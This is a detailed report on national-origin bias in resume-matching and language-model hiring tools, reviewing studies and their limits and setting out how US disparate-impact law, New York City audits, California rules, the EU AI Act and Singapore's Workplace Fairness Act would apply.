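In Deshpande and colleagues' tf-idf experiment, Chinese resumes received 11% of the selections, the fewest of any group. In Tan and colleagues' study, Chinese markers did best. The studies compare different people, so these results don't show that matchers used to disadvantage Chinese candidates and now favour them.

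The Chinese candidates in the 2020 study had studied or started work in China, and their qualifications may have suited the jobs less well. Tan and colleagues gave their Chinese candidates the same education and work history as the other candidates, and marked them as Chinese with details typical of people who grew up in Singapore, such as Mandarin and a Chinese orchestra. The same matcher could give very different results for an accountant from Shanghai and a Singaporean accountant who speaks Mandarin.

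The methods also score resumes differently. Tf-idf counts Mandarin toward a match only if the ad mentions it, whereas a language model can count it as useful without any matching word. A fair comparison would run tf-idf, Word2Vec and a language model on the same resumes and ads. Tan and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could do this without collecting new data.

Their study is relevant to national origin in the EEOC's broad sense, which includes a group's linguistic characteristics. It doesn't show how a language model treats foreign degrees or work experience abroad, which Oreopoulos found mattered to employers in Toronto.

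### When names matter less than the rest of the text

Changing only the name on a resume now often produces small gaps in language models' decisions, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on callback decisions for entry-level US jobs. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended callbacks for candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

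One model is too few to represent 2023, but results also changed over time among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. A vendor that updates its language model needs to repeat its tests, since the new version may have a different bias or none. The study covers race and gender, so it can't show whether national-origin gaps have changed in the same way.

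*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found that recent models had less bias related to gender and race but still had significant bias related to educational background. The study used English text and a US setting and didn't test national origin. But schools are markers of national origin, so a model with strong preferences about education could disadvantage people who studied abroad even if it ignored their names.

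Phrasing might have a similar effect. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rated job interviews with 99 people in India and 95 in the UK and Ireland. The models received transcripts with names, cities and other identifying details removed. Both gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability. Given one random transcript from India and one from the UK or Ireland, GPT-4o would score the Indian one lower about 76% of the time and Gemini about 80%, counting ties as half.

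The researchers then adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, and the use of hesitant or confident words. The British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that the models give higher scores to Western ways of speaking.

This is direct evidence of a gap between countries, but it isn't clear that language caused it. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23. About half of the British participants were 30 or older, so they may have had better examples of work experience to talk about. The British group also spoke English as their first language. The researchers have no ratings from human recruiters to show whether the British answers were better. A stronger test would have Indian and British speakers put the same answers into their own words, as suggested earlier for work histories.

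Rao and colleagues also put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts and found no robust effect. But all the names were Indian and differed only in gender, region and caste. GPT-4o didn't clearly distinguish between these groups of Indians, but the test doesn't show whether it would treat an Indian name and a British name alike.

A matcher could therefore pass a name-swap test and still respond to languages, schools or phrasing. Since many employers remove names, testing the other markers first may be more useful.

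### Resumes and ads in different languages

In international hiring, a resume and an ad may be in different languages, which adds a source of disparity that the Singapore experiments didn't examine. *conSultantBERT* (2021), a paper about a matcher for a multinational company, reports that many ads in the Netherlands are in Dutch but around 10% of resumes are in English. The paper warns that the language of a resume correlates with nationality, so a matcher that favours one language may also favour one nationality.

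Older methods are bad at matching resumes to job ads in another language. With tf-idf, a Dutch ad and an English resume share little except names, numbers and software, so even an ideal candidate gets a low score. Word2Vec vectors trained on several languages tend to form a separate cluster for each language. A multilingual text embedding model can do much better because it places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever language they are in. Using one could therefore reduce this source of disparity.

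*Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval* (Laosaengpha, Tativannarat and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on Thai and English job titles. For each title, a model searched for other titles with the same meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct titles that appeared in the top ten results, first when the model searched one language at a time and then when it searched both together. In the last column, 0 means the results contained the two languages in the right proportions.

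| Model | Thai titles only | English titles only | Both together | Language bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 60.4% | 61.5% | 47.5% | 1.96 |
| BGE-M3 | 65.6% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 3.95 |
| Laosaengpha and colleagues' model | 81.6% | 79.9% | 64.5% | 0.39 |

BGE-M3 was better than LaBSE at searching either language on its own but worse at searching both. The reason is that it strongly preferred titles in the language of the query, so an English query filled the list with English titles and left out good Thai ones. (Part of the drop for every model is unavoidable, because searching both languages roughly doubles the number of correct titles competing for ten places.)

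The bias measure compares the share of each language in the results with its share among the correct answers. If P is the correct share and Q is the actual one, the formula for each query is:

P(Thai) × log(P(Thai) / Q(Thai)) + P(English) × log(P(English) / Q(English))

If half of the correct titles are Thai but only 10% of the results are, the value is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. An average of 3.95 is therefore very high and implies that many of the lists contained almost nothing in one of the languages. A tester could use the same formula for resumes by replacing the correct share with each language's share of qualified candidates.

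Training can reduce the bias. Laosaengpha and colleagues trained a small multilingual model on 209,785 job postings, partly by moving Thai and English versions of the same job title closer together. That step alone cut the bias from 1.20 to 0.40.

This experiment used job titles, not resumes, so it doesn't measure a disparity between people. But a bias toward the query's language could easily produce an own-country effect. If a company in Shanghai posts an ad in Chinese, a matcher like BGE-M3 might rank resumes written in Chinese first, even if none of them mentions a place. Indian accountants, who often write their resumes in English, would then rank lower, though they might do well with an English ad.

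A model can do well across languages and still prefer one of them. Gasco (2026), in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, reports that the competition's leading systems did nearly as well when matching between English and Spanish as in the wider multilingual task, but the competition's bias test concerned gender. BGE-M3 also did well when it searched one language at a time, and its preference became obvious only when it ranked the two languages together. Testers should therefore pool resumes in all the relevant languages.

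An employer can also translate all resumes and job ads into one language before matching. The ManpowerGroup pipeline does something similar by summarising every resume and ad in English. Translation should remove most of the preference for a particular language, but its quality then matters, especially for qualifications and job titles with no exact equivalent.

### The missing test of the ad's country

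No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the ad's country along with the candidate's. The ManpowerGroup audit kept each ad the same for every variant, as Tan and colleagues did, and Rao and colleagues used a general interview with no particular job, so none of these studies can detect an own-country effect. The Thai–English experiment comes closest because it varies the language on both sides, but it involves no candidates.

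The missing test would need fairly little computation. Someone could apply the marker-swap design described earlier to Tan and colleagues' 100 ads, with four versions of each. Comparing each version with the 41 resumes for that job would take 16,400 scores per model, about a third of the number of profiles each model judged in Gao and colleagues' race test. The tester would first need to give every group equally impressive activities, so that a basketball captain isn't compared with an ordinary member of the cricket team.

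## Judging a disparity under employment law and audit rules

An employer that finds a gap between Chinese, Indian and Malaysian candidates also needs to know whether the gap is lawful. US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a person's origin. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that screens out one group more than another without enough justification.

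A matcher with no field for national origin can still be used to discriminate intentionally, as when a developer lowers the weight of "mumbai" to keep Indian candidates off the shortlist. An employer that buys an ordinary matcher and never looks at who gets selected probably isn't discriminating intentionally, so a claim against that employer would normally rest on disparate impact.

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how the company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even without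 intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and the text explicitly includes national origin.

### How a claim against a matcher would work

The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a racial imbalance between two kinds of job wasn't enough to show this. A gap in who gets hired is therefore weak evidence against a matcher if recruiters chose from its shortlist. The two experiments with Singapore resumes avoid this problem because no recruiter took part, but they can't rule out differences in qualifications. A test that swaps only the origin markers would be much better evidence of causation.

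The employer can then defend the matcher by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Li and colleagues' results would give an employer some support, since 62% of the resumes that Word2Vec selected were qualified, compared with 39% of the whole pool. GloVe would be harder to defend for the Indian ads, where its accuracy was only 40%. Even the 62% is indirect evidence, because it measures agreement with people who read the same resumes, and nobody checked how well any of the candidates would have done the job.

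If the defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Down-weighting by p-ratio looks like a good alternative for Word2Vec, where it made the selections much more even without lowering match accuracy. The employer could reply that nobody has tested the weights on new resumes. An employer using tf-idf would have a stronger reply, because the same correction made that matcher much less accurate.

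### What the four-fifths rule can establish

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines and is not part of Title VII. Passing or failing it does not by itself decide whether an employer is liable under Title VII.

Even shortlists longer than ten often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose an employer shortlists 20 of 200 applicants at random, with 100 applicants from each of two countries. Any split more uneven than 11 to 9 fails the rule, and this happens 48% of the time. The employer would have to shortlist about 280 of 2,800 applicants to reduce the false alarm rate to 5%.

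Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. In *Hazelwood* (1977), the Supreme Court said that differences of more than two or three standard deviations are grounds for suspicion, at least in large samples.

US law didn't govern the Singapore figures, but they can illustrate its tests. Over all nine ads, the selection-rate ratios were 0.24 for tf-idf and 0.27 for Word2Vec (from the rebuilt counts), both far below the four-fifths threshold. With the table headings corrected, Word2Vec selected Malaysian resumes in 40 of 261 chances (15.3%) and Chinese resumes in 18 of 432 (4.2%). If the selections were independent, that gap would be about five standard deviations.

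But the shortlists may overlap. If all nine were identical, each with four Malaysian and two Chinese candidates, the totals would be almost the same, but random selection would give Malaysians at least four of those six places about 14% of the time. Experts for the two sides could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same table. Only a list of who was selected for each ad would resolve the disagreement.

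### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, as quoted by the Justice Department, objects that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) interprets the order as telling the EEOC to eliminate such claims from its enforcement, which makes it hard for the agency to pursue cases over hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 also prioritizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

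On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, were unconstitutional. The office argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid such results. It cited *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

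On that view, an employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary selection methods are job related. Any matcher that finds qualified people more often than chance would probably pass. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness and uses the word "necessity". The opinion acknowledges that Congress passed the 1991 law partly to override a decision that had left the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff.

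The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain available. An applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim over a matcher, but the EEOC probably won't take it up.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its place in the EEOC's regulations. The agency plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and Ogletree Deakins reported a target of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for the effective date. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the rescission to the White House for review, but the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December. According to the National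 Law Review, the change wouldn't alter how other agencies apply the guidelines. The calculation will remain useful either way, and courts can keep using it as a rough guide.

The EEOC has given national origin more prominence in its work on intentional discrimination, focusing on employers who prefer foreign workers. In February 2025 the agency announced a settlement of about $1.4 million with LeoPalace, a resort in Guam, over claims that it had given Japanese employees better pay and benefits than others. The case did not involve software, but a US staffing firm whose ads and preferred candidates both come from India could also attract the EEOC's attention if it knew that its matcher favoured Indian candidates and kept it for that reason.

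### The Workday case

The main US test of these questions is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it screened him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

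Workday supplies the software and wasn't going to employ Mobley, but in 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the court refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. Gao and colleagues describe these as class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. According to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026), the case also includes claims under California employment law. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called that argument "odd" at a hearing covered in Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

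A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that it can go forward, not that Workday's software discriminates. These accounts don't list national origin among the grounds for the claims, so the case may establish who is liable for a matcher without establishing how to prove a disparity between countries. The agent theory matters most for vendors, since one vendor's matcher can screen applicants for thousands of employers.

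### What a New York City audit would miss

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of many automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each category's selection rate, or its scoring rate if the tool gives scores, and compares it with the highest category's rate. The categories are based on sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not on national origin.

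The law uses the categories in the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which large employers list their workers by race, ethnicity and sex. The form's definition of "Asian" includes China, India and Malaysia as examples, so an audit would combine the three groups. The table applies the split from the tf-idf experiment (10, 38 and 42 selections) to a larger, invented pool.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
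|---|---|---|---|
| White | 450 | 90 | 20.0% |
| **Asian, as the audit reports it** | 450 | 90 | 20.0% |
| Chinese | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |
| Indian | 150 | 38 | 25.3% |
| Malaysian | 150 | 42 | 28.0% |

The published ratio between Asian and white applicants would be 1, indicating parity, even though the ratio between Chinese and Malaysian applicants is 0.24. Breaking down the results by candidates' country would reveal this gap, but the auditor would also need to separate them by the ad's country to detect an own-country effect.

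The law can also exempt firms from disclosure if they use a tool alongside human decision-makers, and the firms themselves decide whether they qualify, according to *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025). Most matchers pass a shortlist to a recruiter, so this exemption could cover many of the tools discussed here. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Wilson and Caliskan want future audits to consider national origin.

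The categories now have an uncertain basis because the EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, to end the EEO-1 requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). New York may have to rewrite a definition that refers to the requirement. Losing the EEO-1 report matters less for national origin, because the report never separated Chinese workers from Indian ones.

### California, the European Union and Singapore

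Other places have broader rules, but they protect different characteristics.

| Rules | Grounds closest to national origin | Main relevance to a matcher | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 regulations | National origin and ancestry | Cover discrimination by automated systems, including through proxies | In force since October 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Grounds in other EU law, mainly racial or ethnic origin | Requires checks on high-risk recruitment systems | Originally August 2026; a proposal would delay this to December 2027 at the latest |
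| Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act | Nationality, race and language ability | Covers hiring decisions made on these grounds | Planned for the end of 2027 |

California's regulations fit this problem best. They apply the state's existing employment law to automated decision systems and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A foreign university or a hometown could well qualify. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. The regulations don't require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that has run a marker-swap test and acted on the results would therefore be in a better position than one that never tested.

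The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk, which, as Gao and colleagues note, brings conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. Developers must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This is where national origin gets complicated. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers racial and ethnic origin but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth isn't enough by itself to establish ethnic origin. EU citizens have separate protection when they work in another member state, but an Indian accountant applying to a firm in Paris would probably have to argue that the matcher disadvantaged an ethnic group. (The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so employers should check which date now applies.)

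Singapore's Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act in January 2025. Its protected characteristics include nationality, so it covers a Malaysian citizen whom an employer rejects for being Malaysian. A naturalised Singaporean born in Chennai has the same nationality as other Singaporeans and might have to rely on race instead. Employers may still prefer citizens and permanent residents, and may require a language that the job needs. The Act targets decisions made because of a protected characteristic, so a neutral resume matcher with unequal results looks harder to challenge in Singapore than in California.

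### The records an employer would need

To detect the disparities in the Singapore experiments, an employer would need more than its usual hiring records:

- the full text of each ad, where it came from, and any language or local experience the job requires
- every resume that the matcher scored, with its score and rank, including those it didn't select
- the version of the matcher, its settings and the length of the shortlist
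- the people whom recruiters then chose
- each candidate's national origin, preferably from a voluntary question
- a judgement of who was qualified, from someone who hasn't seen the ranking.

National origin is difficult to ask applicants about because, although Title VII doesn't ban the question outright, a rejected applicant could use it as evidence that the employer cared about the answer. The usual precaution is to collect the data on a separate form and keep them from anyone who makes hiring decisions. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas similarly told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its race and sex data, and that the company breaks the law as soon as the data even partly motivate a decision.

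Federal policy gives employers little reason to collect more data. In addition to ending the EEO-1, the EEOC has proposed to drop the record-keeping requirements attached to the Uniform Guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York City among the states and cities that still require demographic reports. But reports based on broad racial categories wouldn't show disparities by national origin.

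A marker-swap test doesn't require real applicants to disclose their national origin, because the tester writes the resumes. An employer can run it before buying the software to see whether the matcher treats a resume differently when Shanghai is replaced with Mumbai, but the test can't show what happened to the employer's actual applicants.

### Whether an employer may correct the gap

Reserving shortlist places for each national origin is the riskiest correction under US law. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of national origin, race, colour, religion or sex. Ranking each country's candidates separately has much the same effect as giving each country its own cutoff. An employer could argue that a resume matcher isn't a "test", but that would be a weak defence for a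 system that openly uses national origin.

The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action, for race in *Weber* (1979) and for sex in *Johnson* (1987), where employers were addressing a clear imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group. Those decisions still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out. But in June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on such plans, which had also covered measures based on national origin. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A low selection ratio from a matcher would be a weak basis for such a plan, especially when the employer could fix the matcher instead.

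Redaction and down-weighting are easier to defend because they apply the same rule to every resume. Timing also matters. In *Ricci*, the Court ruled against New Haven for discarding exam results after people had taken the exam, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable had it used them. The Court also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. By analogy, removing city names before a matcher is used should be safer than rerunning a shortlist because it had too few Chinese candidates.

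The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a change that doesn't mention race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A court that accepted this argument and applied it to national origin might object if a developer adjusted the p-ratio threshold until the three countries had equal selection rates. The developer would have a better case for removing "shanghai" because the word is irrelevant to whether someone can audit a bank, and then checking that the matcher still finds qualified auditors without it.
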